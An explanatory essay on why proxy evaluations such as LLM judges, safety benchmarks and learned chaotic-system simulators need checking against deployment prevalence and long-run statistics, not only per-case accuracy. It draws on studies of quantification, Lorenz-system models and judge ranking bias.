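# Validating proxy evaluations by deployment statistics rather than case-by-case accuracy

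## What does a proxy evaluation have to match?

A proxy evaluation is a test, simulator, automated judge or reward model (a model that learns to score outputs as people would) that people use in place of the real thing because the real thing is slow, expensive, dangerous or not yet released. Doctors running a drug trial measure blood pressure instead of strokes, which take years to occur. Climate scientists run a simplified model of the atmosphere because the full equations would take too long to solve. A company about to release a chatbot wants to know how it will behave with millions of users. To estimate this, the company collects test prompts and has another language model grade the replies to produce a score.

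The *proxy* is what the evaluator has available, such as the blood pressure reading, the simplified atmosphere or the graded replies. The *target* is the quantity in real deployment that the proxy stands in for, such as the share of the chatbot's replies next month that give dangerous advice. That share is a *prevalence*, the share of cases in a stated population that show a given behaviour. For a released system, the population is the *deployment distribution*, the mix of requests that users send, with each request counted as often as they send it. This mix includes many requests about homework and recipes and very few about bomb-making.

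The standard for trusting a proxy evaluation depends on what the evaluation is used for. The natural requirement that it get individual cases right is stricter than necessary for some purposes and, less obviously, too lax for others.

### Four levels of agreement

*Per-instance accuracy* is the share of cases on which the proxy gives the same answer as the target. For example, if a *judge* (a language model that grades or compares other models' outputs) agrees with a human expert on 93 of 100 replies, its per-instance accuracy is 93%.

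*Aggregate fidelity* is agreement on a summary, such as a rate, a mean or a ranking of systems. For example, the judge and the expert agree in this sense if both put the failure rate at 30%, even if they marked different replies as failures.

*Distributional fidelity* is agreement on the whole distribution of outcomes, including spread and tails. For example, simulated conversations with this property reproduce the average length of real chats and also the rare ones that run to 300 turns.

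A proxy evaluation has *response fidelity* if its statistics change in the same way as the deployment statistics when the system, its inputs or the pressure on it changes. For example, after a new round of safety training, the failure rate halves both in the test and among users.

A proxy that was right on every case in deployment would match at all four levels. Real proxies make mistakes, so they can match at some levels but not others.

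Statisticians knew about the first gap, between cases and rates, long before language models. Hopkins and King (2010) observed in *A Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science* that most methods of automated text analysis aim to classify individual documents well, whereas social scientists want to know the proportion of documents in a category. Machine-learning researchers now treat estimating this proportion as a separate task, called "learning to quantify", with its own methods and measures of success. *LeQua@CLEF2022* (2021) announced a competition in it.

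### Two judges and ten thousand replies

Suppose 3,000 of a chatbot's 10,000 replies are failures. Judge A catches every failure but also flags 10% of the good replies. Judge B misses a third of the failures and flags a seventh of the good replies. The developers then improve the chatbot so that only 1,000 of 10,000 replies are failures, but each judge still misses the same share of failures and flags the same share of good replies.

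| True failures | Judge | Failures caught | Good replies flagged | Reported failure rate | Per-instance accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 (30%) | A | 3,000 | 700 | 37% | 93% |
| 3,000 (30%) | B | 2,000 | 1,000 | 30% | 80% |
| 1,000 (10%) | A | 1,000 | 900 | 19% | 91% |
| 1,000 (10%) | B | 667 | 1,286 | 19.5% | 84% |

At the start, Judge B gives exactly the right rate even though it makes almost three times as many mistakes as Judge A, because its 1,000 missed failures and 1,000 false alarms cancel out. Judge A's mistakes are all in the same direction, so its rate is wrong.

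After the improvement, Judge B's missed failures and false flags no longer cancel, because there are fewer failures to miss and more good replies to flag by mistake. Its reported failure rate is now nearly double the true rate, yet its per-instance accuracy rises from 80% to 84%. Someone who tracked only accuracy would conclude that Judge B had become more trustworthy in the month its reported rate became wrong.

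Kloos, Karch and colleagues (2023), in *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning*, give the general formula. Write π for the true prevalence of failures, t for the share of failures that the judge catches, and f for the share of good replies that it wrongly flags. On average,

reported rate = π·t + (1 − π)·f.

With fixed error rates, the reported rate equals π only when π = f / (f + 1 − t). For Judge B, this is (1/7) / (1/7 + 1/3) = 0.30, so its perfect match at 30% was luck. For Judge A, it is 1, so the reported rate would be right only for a chatbot that failed every time.

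More data does not help. Kloos and colleagues give the example of a classifier that detects solar panels in satellite pictures and is correct on 98% of roofs with panels and 97% of roofs without. In a town of 1,000 houses, 100 of them with panels, it counts 125. In a city of 10,000 houses, 1,000 of them with panels, it counts 1,250, which is still 25% too high.

The error in an estimated rate is the difference between the number of false alarms and the number of misses, divided by the number of cases, so it can't exceed the judge's overall error rate. A judge with 93% per-instance accuracy can therefore be wrong about the rate by zero to seven percentage points, and Judge A is at the high end of that range. Jerzak, King and Strezhnev (2023) make the same point in *An Improved Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science* about a classifier that sorts 60% of documents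 correctly into eight categories. Its estimate for a single category may be off by as much as 40 percentage points.

When failures are rare, even a small error rate can badly distort the measured failure rate. Suppose 10 replies in 100,000 are failures, and a judge catches all of them but wrongly flags one good reply in a thousand. Its per-instance accuracy is 99.9%, yet it flags about 110 replies per 100,000, 11 times the true number of failures. A method can also be highly accurate while missing every rare event. Jerzak and colleagues cite the rule "war never occurs", which is right for over 99% of pairs of countries in any given year but useless for studying war.

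The formula also bears on response fidelity, because when the true rate changes, the reported rate changes by t − f times as much. This factor is 0.9 for Judge A and about 0.52 for Judge B. When the true failure rate fell by 20 points, Judge A's reported rate fell by 18 and Judge B's by 10.5. Judge A is therefore much better for measuring how much the fix helped, even though its reported level was wrong from the beginning.

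This shrinking can make weak systems look better than they are and strong systems look worse. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. It overrates any system whose true accuracy is below 75% and underrates any system above that. Evaluators can correct for this bias with a sample of answers that people have graded by hand, but they commonly report the uncorrected figure.

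Compensating errors also occur in proxies far more elaborate than a single judge. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast the misbehaviour of an unreleased OpenAI model by using it to replay earlier real conversations. They split the forecast error into a part caused by differences between the replay environment and the live product, and a part caused by using conversations with an older model. The two parts could have opposite signs and partly cancel.

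A proxy that matches the target once may be accurate, or it may have two errors of equal size that cancel out. Measuring the errors separately or checking the match again at a different prevalence distinguishes these cases.

### The decision sets the standard

Whether Judge A or Judge B is the better judge has no answer until someone says what the judge is for.

A proxy needs per-instance accuracy when its output decides what happens to each case. If Judge B filters outgoing messages, it blocks 3,000 replies, which is the correct total, but it lets 1,000 harmful replies through and blocks 1,000 harmless ones. Similarly, if a model grades patients for urgency, admitting a healthy patient does not make up for sending a sick one home. These uses also require a judgment about which mistake is worse.

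Other decisions depend only on aggregate statistics. A manager deciding how many human reviewers to hire needs a rate, and a team choosing between two candidate models needs a ranking. A company deciding whether to release a model needs a forecast of how often it will misbehave, which can be fairly rough. Williams and colleagues say they care less about the absolute error in a frequency than about large multiplicative errors, which change the expected amount of harm. By that standard, if the true rate is 12 cases per 100,000, a forecast of 10 is a success and a forecast of 1 is a failure, though both absolute errors are tiny.

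A judge needs the least accuracy when it is used only to rank systems, provided that t and f are the same for every system compared. By the formula above, the reported failure rate then rises with the true one whenever t is larger than f, so both judges would correctly rank a chatbot that fails 10% of the time above one that fails 30% of the time, even while misreporting the rates. But equal t and f across systems are not guaranteed. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) points to AgentRewardBench, a public collection of runs by AI agents with grades from both experts and models. The experts' grades put Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while those from GPT-4o-mini, a small judge model, put GPT-4o first. Sampling noise aside, that cannot happen if the judge errs equally often on every agent.

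Tuning a proxy for one decision can also make it worse for another. Jerzak and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. People mind losing an important email more than seeing some spam, so engineers set the filter to let doubtful messages through. This makes sense for individual messages, but it makes the contents of the spam folder a biased estimate of how much spam a person receives.

Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, give a formal test of whether a benchmark records enough evidence for a particular decision. The evidence is sufficient exactly when no two candidates with identical evidence call for different actions. They applied this test to Tox21, a public set of toxicity measurements on chemical compounds, using the results of seven assays as the evidence and the result of an eighth as the thing to decide. They grouped the compounds that had identical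 results on all seven assays. They report that 97.9% of the groups contained both possible results for the eighth.

This result makes the seven assays look worse than they are, because one exception is enough to make a group mixed. Predicting the majority answer in each group was wrong for only 1.19% of compounds. But that error rate is low mostly because one answer is so common, as with the "war never occurs" rule. By Mansouri and Arai's measure of leftover ambiguity, even the best possible use of the seven results leaves 85% of the error one would make by ignoring them and giving every compound the most common answer.

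Whether a laboratory should pay for the eighth assay depends on what the assay costs relative to a wrong decision, so the same test with the same error rate can be good enough for one buyer and not for another. In a replay on held-out compounds, Mansouri and Arai found that measuring the unclear cases was worthwhile if one measurement cost less than about 1.2% of the cost of a wrong decision. In a similar exercise on materials, which used formation energy as evidence for decisions about the band gap (an electronic property), the break-even point was 20.7%.

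### Why a benchmark score is not an estimate of anything in deployment

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a rule for scoring them, and its score is an average over those cases. A prevalence in deployment is an average over what users send. Suppose a model fails with probability p(x) on requests of type x. If type x makes up a share b(x) of the benchmark and a share d(x) of real traffic, then

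benchmark failure rate = Σ b(x)·p(x), and deployment failure rate = Σ d(x)·p(x).

A model's overall failure rates in the test and in deployment generally match only if each kind of case makes up the same share of both, or if the model fails equally often on every kind of case. Developers who want a demanding safety test fill it with hard cases, so neither condition holds. The formula also makes the favorable assumption that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does with users.

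Developers acknowledge this in their own reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's current flagship model, reports results on difficult examples from real traffic, chosen because existing models handled them badly. It warns that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic". OpenAI included the same sentence with its scores for GPT-5.4, an earlier model.

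Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's scores on difficult prompts with the rates that an automated grader found in real conversations after release. On the difficult prompts, the model gave an unsafe reply about violence 16.9% of the time. In real traffic the rate was 13.7 per 100,000 replies, lower by a factor of about 1,200. For sexual content the rates were 6.7% and 110.2 per 100,000, a factor of about 60, so the category with the lower benchmark rate was eight times as common in real traffic. Because the factor varies this much between categories, dividing benchmark scores by a constant would not give the real rates. For non-violent wrongdoing the benchmark found no failures at all, so no factor could recover the real rate of 11.4 per 100,000.

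OpenAI presents such scores mainly as a way to compare models. This is a more modest use, and the scores often work for it, but not always. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the unsafe rate on difficult prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real traffic fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000.

Capability leaderboards have a milder form of the same problem. Huang takes two leading entries on SWE-bench, a set of 500 programming tasks from public code repositories, with success rates of 79.2% and 78.8%. The first solved more of those 500 tasks, but a gap of 0.4 points doesn't establish that it would also solve more if each repository counted equally, or on some company's own code. Huang compared all 45 pairs of the top ten entries and found that in 39 of them the difference was too small or too uncertain to name a winner by a two-point margin. After correcting for making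 45 comparisons at once, no pair had a clear winner.

To turn a score into an estimate, an evaluator has to specify the population, the weight of each kind of case in it, and the source of the labels. Cui (2026), in *The Statistical Compass*, therefore names the target before choosing a procedure. The evaluator can then reweight the benchmark towards real traffic, if the benchmark contains every kind of case that matters, or sample from real traffic directly instead.

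A higher benchmark score does not substitute for any of this. Mansouri and Arai built an artificial setting in which they could give a model zero error on everything the benchmark measured, while the deployment decision also depended on a quantity the benchmark left out. Where that quantity mattered most, perfect benchmark results settled the decision for only 45.4% of candidates. In a related comparison, the model with the smallest benchmark error could certify 6 of its top 100 candidates, while a model with a larger error could certify all 100 because what it had learned happened to cover the missing quantity.

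## Can a model that is accurate at each step get the long-run behaviour wrong?

Each step in a simulator starts from the result of the previous step, so an error at one step changes everything after it, whereas a judge's mistake on one reply does not affect how it grades the next. A climate model that is slightly wrong about each hour may still produce the right mix of weather over a century, or it may drift into a climate the Earth has never had, and its accuracy over one hour is not enough to tell which will happen.

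Researchers study this problem on small systems whose equations they know exactly, so they can compare a learned model with the true system over any length of time. A standard test case is a set of three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963.

### Lorenz's three equations

When the ground heats a layer of air from below, warm air rises, cools and sinks again in rolling currents. A full description of this convection needs the speed and temperature of the air at every point. Lorenz kept only three variables, which makes his system a *reduced-order model*, a model with far fewer variables than the system it represents:

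dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − βz

Here x measures how strongly the air circulates, y the temperature difference between rising and sinking air, and z how far the vertical temperature profile departs from a straight line. Researchers usually set σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 8/3.

From almost any starting point, the state (x, y, z) soon approaches a thin set shaped like a pair of wings, called the system's *attractor*, and stays close to it. The state circles one wing for a while, then crosses to the other and back at irregular intervals, without repeating itself.

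The system is *chaotic*, meaning tiny differences between two states grow exponentially on average even though the states stay within a bounded region. *Lyapunov exponents* measure the average rates at which small differences grow or shrink. The Lorenz system has three, about 0.9, 0 and −14.5. The positive exponent means that a small gap between two states grows like e^(0.9t), doubling every 0.77 units of time. The negative exponent describes how fast the system squeezes states onto the attractor. The zero exponent describes differences along the direction of motion, since a state slightly ahead of another on the same path stays slightly ahead on average.

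These numbers put a hard limit on how far ahead the state can be forecast. An error of one millionth grows to size 1 in about 15 units of time, and measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by fewer than 8 units. Forecasting the state 500 units ahead would require starting values to about 195 decimal places and a model with errors just as small. Any model that learns from data, however accurate, will diverge from the true trajectory long before then.

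A model can still get the statistics right. Lorenz called the long-run statistical properties of a system its climate. Louw and Ortega (2025), in *Learning the climate of dynamical systems with state-space systems*, contrast this with the weather, the state at a particular moment. They recall an earlier experiment in which two models predicted a chaotic system well for a short time and then lost the trajectory. One went on to produce output unlike anything in the training data. The other got the climate right, because its output still looked as if it came from the original system.

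### Long-run averages and the distance between distributions

Suppose someone runs Lorenz's equations for a very long time and records the share of time the state spends in each region. These shares form a probability distribution over the attractor. Mathematicians call it an *invariant measure* because the dynamics leave it unchanged. If one draws many states from it and runs them all forward for an hour, the resulting states have the same distribution.

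The distribution is also *ergodic*, which means that averages over time along a single run converge to averages over the distribution. For a quantity f and a run that passes through the states s₁, s₂, …,

(1/T) · [f(s₁) + … + f(s_T)] → average of f over the distribution, as T grows.

If f is 1 when x exceeds 15 and 0 otherwise, this average is a prevalence, the share of time that the circulation is unusually strong.

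An invariant measure is a *physical measure* if this convergence holds for almost every starting point in some region with positive volume. "Almost" allows for exceptions, such as the point where x, y and z are all exactly zero. All three rates of change are zero there, so the state never moves and its long-run averages describe motionless air. This is a solution of Lorenz's equations, but nobody would see it in practice because the slightest disturbance ends it. Orbits like this, whose averages differ from those of nearly all others, are *atypical*.

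Researchers often use the *Wasserstein distance* to measure how far a model's distribution is from the true one. If one distribution is a pile of sand and the other is the shape the sand should have, the Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible average distance the grains must move to form that shape. It also limits the error in long-run averages. If the Wasserstein distance is 0.7, the model's long-run average of any quantity that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance between states can be wrong by at most 0.7.

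### Small errors, wrong attractor

Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024), in *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, trained neural networks to imitate the Lorenz system. They used *neural ODEs*, in which a network outputs the rates of change of x, y and z, and a numerical solver turns these into a trajectory. They trained on 10,000 points from one orbit and penalised the squared error of a single step of 0.01 time units. On 8,000 test points, the average relative error in the rates of change was under 5%, which is a success by the ordinary standards of machine learning.

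When they then let the model run by itself, it traced an orbit unlike almost every orbit of the true system. Over runs of 50,000 steps, the Wasserstein distance between its distribution and the true one was 18.97, on an attractor roughly 40 to 50 units across. The average state alone was off by 15.2. Adding training data from outside the attractor did not fix the problem.

A model can have accurate outputs and a badly wrong *Jacobian*, the matrix of its partial derivatives, which gives the effect of a small change in each input on each output. For example, adding 0.01·sin(1000x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 10. Lyapunov exponents depend on the Jacobian at every step of an orbit, so a model with wrong slopes makes small differences grow or shrink at the wrong rate even when each of its predictions is close.

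Park and colleagues added a second penalty, for errors in the Jacobian, and trained three kinds of neural network again: a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the plainest kind; a ResNet, in which layers add corrections to their inputs; and a Fourier neural operator (FNO), which works on the frequency components of its input.

| Network | Training | Wasserstein distance | Error in Lyapunov exponents | Error in average state |
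|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | One step only | 18.97 | 9.70 | 15.22 |
| MLP | With Jacobian | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| ResNet | One step only | 1.36 | 10.85 | 0.78 |
| ResNet | With Jacobian | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| FNO | One step only | 10.54 | 22.16 | 9.43 |
| FNO | With Jacobian | 1.31 | 0.05 | 0.97 |

Matching the Jacobian cut the Wasserstein distance by a factor of 8 to 28 and the error in the exponents by a factor of more than 400.

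How badly one-step training failed depended on the network. The ResNet came about as close to the true distribution without the Jacobian as the FNO did with it, but its one-step accuracy would not have identified it. In the search for good network settings, the best MLP had a relative error of 1.03% and the best ResNet 1.31%, but the MLP's Wasserstein distance was 14 times as large.

Checking only one long-run statistic, the rate at which small errors grow, would not have exposed the problem either. Park and colleagues report Lyapunov exponents of 0.87, 0.01 and −4.82 for a one-step model of the Lorenz system. The first exponent measures that growth rate and is nearly right, but the third should be about −14.5. The sum of the three exponents is the rate at which the system shrinks volumes of states. Lorenz's equations fix this sum at −(10 + 1 + 8/3), or about −13.7, but for the learned model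 it was −3.9.

The same pattern appeared in other systems. The largest exponent of the Rössler system, another set of three chaotic equations, is 0.067. The Jacobian-matching model's was 0.061, but the one-step model's was 0.0008, so it had lost nearly all of the chaos. Park and colleagues also tested models on a 127-variable version of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard test case for chaos that is spread out in space. The best one-step model got 2 of the first 64 exponents right to within 10%, and the best Jacobian-matching model got more than half.

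Training on several steps at once also helps, even though it doesn't use the Jacobian explicitly. When a model predicts 50 steps in a row, the Jacobian determines how the error at each step carries over to the next, so a wrong Jacobian raises the penalty. The Wasserstein distance after this training was 1.42 for the MLP and 0.51 for the ResNet. However, the third exponent only reached about −10 to −11, and the model still produced atypical orbits from some starting points.

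### How a model can follow a true orbit and still be wrong

Shadowing theory, a branch of mathematics, seems to imply that a model that is accurate at each step cannot get the long-run behaviour wrong. In certain chaotic systems, if a model's outputs and Jacobian are both close enough to the true system's, every orbit of the model stays close to some orbit of the true system for all time. That true orbit starts from a slightly different point and is said to *shadow* the model's orbit.

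A learned model's run can stay close to a real solution of the true equations, called a shadowing orbit, and still have the wrong long-run averages if that solution is one that almost never occurs. Similarly, a fair coin could produce any sequence of tosses that comes from a coin weighted to land heads 55% of the time. Every toss in the weighted coin's sequence is possible for a fair coin, but the long-run share of heads is wrong.

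Park and colleagues prove that a model's long-run statistics will be accurate with high probability under three assumptions.

- The true system is *uniformly hyperbolic*: everywhere on the attractor, small differences grow in some directions and shrink in the others, at rates that never fall below a fixed minimum.
- The model's errors in both output and Jacobian stay small at every state that the model itself visits.
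- The shadowing orbits are typical.

An ordinary test set cannot show that the model's errors stay small in every state it reaches. Test points from the true attractor represent states in proportion to how often the real system visits them, but when the model runs on its own, its errors affect which states it visits. This resembles the mismatch between benchmark cases and real traffic, except that here the proxy generates its own inputs.

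The proof relies heavily on the assumption that shadowing orbits are typical, meaning that these true orbits have the right averages. A model that stays close to such an orbit must then have nearly the right averages too. Park and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation. The theorem also doesn't strictly cover the Lorenz system, which is not uniformly hyperbolic, so the good results there are evidence that the explanation also holds for systems the proof doesn't cover.

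The Jacobian-matching method does fail in one of Park and colleagues' tests, which used a "plucked" tent map. A tent map stretches an interval and folds it back on itself, and its graph looks like a tent. The plucked version has extra kinks. With strong kinks, the true exponent was 0.32, but the Jacobian-matching model gave 0.50 despite fitting the map reasonably accurately. Park and colleagues suggest atypical shadowing as a possible cause, since earlier work had found it in maps of this kind. Misplaced kinks may also contribute, because the slope jumps at each kink and a model that puts one slightly in the wrong place has the wrong slope there.

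Louw and Ortega reach a similar condition by forecasting a probability distribution of states instead of a single state. In general, their bound on the error of such a forecast grows exponentially with time, as it does for single trajectories. But the gap between the forecast and the true distribution settles at a fixed size if the system has two properties. It must be *structurally stable*, which means that a small enough change to the system leaves its orbits the same up to a continuous change of coordinates. It must also carry almost any reasonable starting distribution towards the same final one. Under a slightly stronger form of stability, this gap shrinks towards zero as the model improves.

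The model again has to be close in its derivatives as well as its outputs. Louw and Ortega note that people usually train such models on outputs alone, and suggest that including the derivatives might work better. The Lorenz system is not structurally stable either, though it behaved as the theorem describes in their simulations.

### Training on the long-run behaviour itself

Park and colleagues could match the Jacobian because they had the true equations. Researchers who have only measurements of a river or a brain can't do this, and even with the equations, the Jacobian of a large system can take a lot of computation. Other methods therefore get the missing information from the data.

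DySLIM (Schiff et al., 2024) adds penalties for differences between the model's long-run distribution and that of the data. In *Watch your neighbors*, Ko, Giraldo and Lee (2026) instead track how small groups of nearby states move. For each data point, they find other points close to it and record where those points go next. The group stretches in some directions and shrinks in others, which gives much of the information in the Jacobian. They penalise the model during training if it moves the group differently. Measurement noise hides the movement of the nearest points, so they leave out those closer than eight times the estimated noise.

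Ko and colleagues compared both methods with plain ten-step training on three chaotic systems, at noise levels of 1%, 5% and 10%. At 1% noise, plain training predicted the near future about as well as the other two methods and also found the right attractor. This doesn't contradict Park and colleagues' result, because training on ten steps at a time already brings in some information about the Jacobian. Even so, in the Lorenz system, plain training gave moderately accurate rates of change over most of the attractor but badly wrong Jacobians.

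With more noise, plain training fell behind on both short-term prediction and long-run statistics. DySLIM was slightly better than the neighbourhood method on long-run statistics, which it optimises directly. The neighbourhood method had the more accurate Jacobians in every setting and the most accurate Lyapunov exponents. The better choice between the two depends on whether the user needs only the distribution of states or also how small disturbances grow.

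Choosing the version of a model with the best short-term accuracy can also lead to worse long-run accuracy. Ko and colleagues found that the settings with the best short-term predictions tended to fit the noise, especially when there was a lot of it. They therefore chose the settings for both methods by long-run accuracy. But they measured that accuracy on noise-free data, which nobody has for a real system, so their results may be better than a practitioner would get.

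Training a model to match long-run behaviour can also make it more accurate at each step. In *Data-Adaptive Learning of Dynamical Systems by Matching Transfer Operators and Invariant Measures*, Huang, Botvinick-Greenhouse and Yang (2026) divided the space of states into cells and trained a model to spend the right share of time in each. Their data were 500 noisy pairs of states from the Lorenz system, each pair 0.05 time units apart. Compared with training on single steps, matching these shares reduced the one-step error from 0.74 to 0.41 and a version of the Wasserstein distance from 12.29 to 9.59. Noise distorts each step but partly averages out in the share of time spent in a cell. In several of the noisy experiments, the model trained on single steps got stuck in a repeating loop that the true system does not have.

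That comparison favours matching the statistics, but it has limits. The model had to learn only the first of the three equations and was given the other two. Training stopped when the penalty had fallen to 5% of its initial value. This took about 2,500 rounds for the invariant measure and 26,000 for single steps, so the single-step model had far more opportunity to fit the noise. A distance of 9.59 is also still large.

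Huang and colleagues supplied two of the equations because an invariant measure does not contain enough information to recover all three. A clock's hour hand and minute hand each spend equal time over every part of the dial, so they have the same invariant measure, though the minute hand moves twelve times as fast. A model with the right distribution of states may therefore move between them wrongly, and may also respond wrongly to an outside push.

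Park and colleagues trained a model with random motion to reproduce the Lorenz system's distribution. The distribution matched well, but the rates of change did not, and the third Lyapunov exponent was about −11.9 instead of −14.5. The model also needed 614,400 data points, compared with 10,000 for Jacobian matching.

Recording movement as well as location removes some of this ambiguity. Huang and colleagues' second method counts how often a state in one cell moves to each of the other cells in the next step, and trains the model to reproduce these transition rates. The two clock hands would have different transition rates. With noise-free data and all three Lorenz equations unknown, this was enough to recover the two-winged attractor.

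## Can a judge that errs on single answers still measure systems correctly?

A judge's mistakes don't build up as a simulator's do, so an evaluator can collect many verdicts from a weak judge and hope the mistakes average out, which they do if they affect every system equally.

Evaluators often use judges for *pairwise comparison*. The judge reads a request and the replies of two systems, then picks the better reply. A system's *win rate* is the share of comparisons it wins.

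### Noise shrinks a lead, bias can reverse it

Suppose system X gives a better reply than system Y in a share w of cases, and the judge is right with probability a whichever system deserves to win. X collects a win when it deserves one and the judge is right, or when it doesn't and the judge is wrong:

observed win rate = a·w + (1 − a)(1 − w) = 1/2 + (2a − 1)(w − 1/2).

If the judge is right 70% of the time (a = 0.7) and X's true win rate is 60% (w = 0.6), the observed win rate is 54%. The judge's errors shrink X's lead over an even score from ten points to four, but X still comes out ahead. This holds for any a above one half, so if a is the same for every pair of systems, the judge still ranks them in the correct order. However, the margin of error on a win rate is about ten points with 100 verdicts and four points with 600, so this judge needs about six times as many verdicts as a perfect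 one to detect the lead.

Suppose the judge also marks X down for its style. If this takes more than four percentage points off X's win rate, the observed rate falls below one half and the judge ranks Y first. Collecting more verdicts then makes the evaluator more confident in the wrong ranking.

Per-instance accuracy does not show whether a judge's errors favor one system. If X's reply is better than Y's 60% of the time, a judge that is right in 65% of those cases and 77.5% of the others is right 70% of the time overall, but it gives X a win rate of 48%.

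Many judges favour the reply in a particular position. *Judging the Judges*, which covers 15 judges and over 150,000 evaluations, found that this bias was not due to chance and varied with the judge and the task. Showing each pair in both orders cancels a constant position bias on average. It does not cancel a preference for long replies, because a system that writes long replies benefits in either position.

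Adjusting the scores for length can also backfire, since a longer answer may be better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested this on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human quality scores. People gave the longer summaries higher scores, and adjusting for length made the judge worse at finding the best candidates. On Nectar, where GPT-4 ranked seven answers to each prompt, the judge found 58% of the true top two answers without the adjustment and 52% with it. The adjustment helped on LLM-Bar, where length was unrelated to the human verdicts. Without human grades, an evaluator can't tell which case applies.

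### Judges that rank better than they grade

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) tested whether 48 judges, including reward models, put systems in the same order as a human-based ranking. Earlier tests had scored judges on single replies without regard to which system wrote them, so they could not detect a bias towards a particular system. The study found that judges that do better on single verdicts do not always rank systems better.

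They also found that some judges widen the gap between strong and weak systems. Under the formula above, random mistakes only shrink the gap, but a judge can widen it if its mistakes tend to favour the stronger system.

In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) observed such mistakes in mathematics, where each answer is either right or wrong. They gave judges two solutions to a problem and asked whether both, one or neither was correct. The best judge, Llama 3.1 70B, judged correctly on about 90% of grade-school problems but only 61% of competition problems.

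When exactly one of the two solutions was correct, the judges' accuracy sometimes approached 100% if the better model had written it, but was often below 20% if the weaker model had. Stephan and colleagues suspect that better models write more convincingly. The team could predict 70% to 75% of the verdicts from features such as word choice and sequences of parts of speech, without checking any mathematics.

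This bias helped with ranking. All the large judges consistently chose more answers from the model with the higher true score, and the judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters did so for over 90% of pairs. But the individual answers that the two best judges chose were on average only 0.3 and 0.9 points more accurate than those of the better model alone. Having the judge solve the problem itself and taking a majority vote of the three answers usually worked at least as well as having it choose.

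These judges date from 2024, and newer ones make fewer mathematical mistakes. Still, a correct ranking doesn't prove that a judge measures skill, because a judge that relied entirely on polish would also rank these models correctly as long as the more skilled models were more polished. It would overrate any model with more polish than skill.

### Five judges and 4,000 battles

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested the claim that judges rank systems well even though they grade single answers badly. They preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the main results. Their data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where a user sends a request, receives replies from two anonymous systems and votes for one. Five judge models re-judged 4,000 of these "battles" between nine systems, with each pair of replies presented in both orders.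 If a judge's two verdicts conflicted, the result counted as a tie.

They measured agreement on single battles with *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. They compared rankings with *Kendall's tau*, the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They hypothesized that the median kappa would be below 0.6 and the median tau above 0.8.

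The median kappa was indeed low, at 0.22. But tau ranged from 0.17 to 0.89 with a median of 0.67, so the hypothesis that rankings stay stable failed. The last two columns of the table cover the 23 pairs of systems with a statistically significant winner in the human votes.

| Judge | Kappa | Tau | Pairs in the wrong order (of 36) | Clear winners found (of 23) | Of these, same as human winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
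| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 | 19 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 | 17 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 | 14 | 7 |

As the optimistic view predicts, Flash-Lite and Haiku often disagreed with individual voters but ranked the systems almost as the voters did. With 25 verdicts, they reliably reproduced the human winner on 22 of the 23 pairs, whereas eight pairs required 50 or more human votes. Sonnet, Opus and Luna did not reliably reproduce the human winner on 6, 8 and 16 pairs respectively, even with the largest samples tested (up to 100 verdicts per pair).

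The direction of a judge's bias mattered as well as its size. Opus scored Anthropic's systems ten points higher than the voters did, and it ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth where the voters had it seventh. Flash-Lite favoured Google's systems by 15.5 points but put only two pairs in the wrong order. The voters had ranked Google's two systems first and fourth and Anthropic's three last, so Flash-Lite's bias mostly widened existing gaps, while favouring Anthropic narrowed or reversed them. Some of Flash-Lite's apparent favouritism may just reflect consistency, since a judge less noisy than single voters would give strong systems more wins.

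The study covers only nine systems, so random mistakes at the judges' observed rates could have produced every one of these tau values. The evidence for bias therefore comes from the pattern across providers. The human reference for each battle is one user's vote, which is a noisy measure of preference rather than correctness. Han and Kim excluded battles in which the user declared a tie, so every tie by a judge counted as a disagreement and lowered kappa. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor results. Han and Kim also dropped a sixth judge after seeing some of the results, and they say the reasons were logistical.

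Evaluators without human labels often check a result by repeating it with a judge from another provider. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 clear pairs, including the one they both got wrong, so checking one against the other added nothing. Requiring either of them to agree with Luna removed most of Luna's errors but left a conclusion for only 8 of the 23 pairs. An evaluator who saw only whether the judges agreed could not tell whether the second judge was removing errors or adding nothing.

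This check would be even weaker if the judges shared errors. In battles where Haiku, Flash-Lite and Luna all named a winner, all three disagreed with the voter 15.8% of the time. If their disagreements were independent, this would happen 3.5% of the time. The difference doesn't prove that the judges share a bias, because good judges would all disagree with a voter who picks the worse reply.

### Close systems and graded scores

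A high rank correlation is easier to get when the systems differ widely. Suppose ten systems fall into five tiers of two, and a judge always ranks systems from different tiers correctly but orders the two systems within each tier at random. It gets 40 of the 45 pairs right and guesses on the other 5, so its tau averages 40/45, or 0.89, even though it doesn't help anyone choose between the two systems in the top tier.

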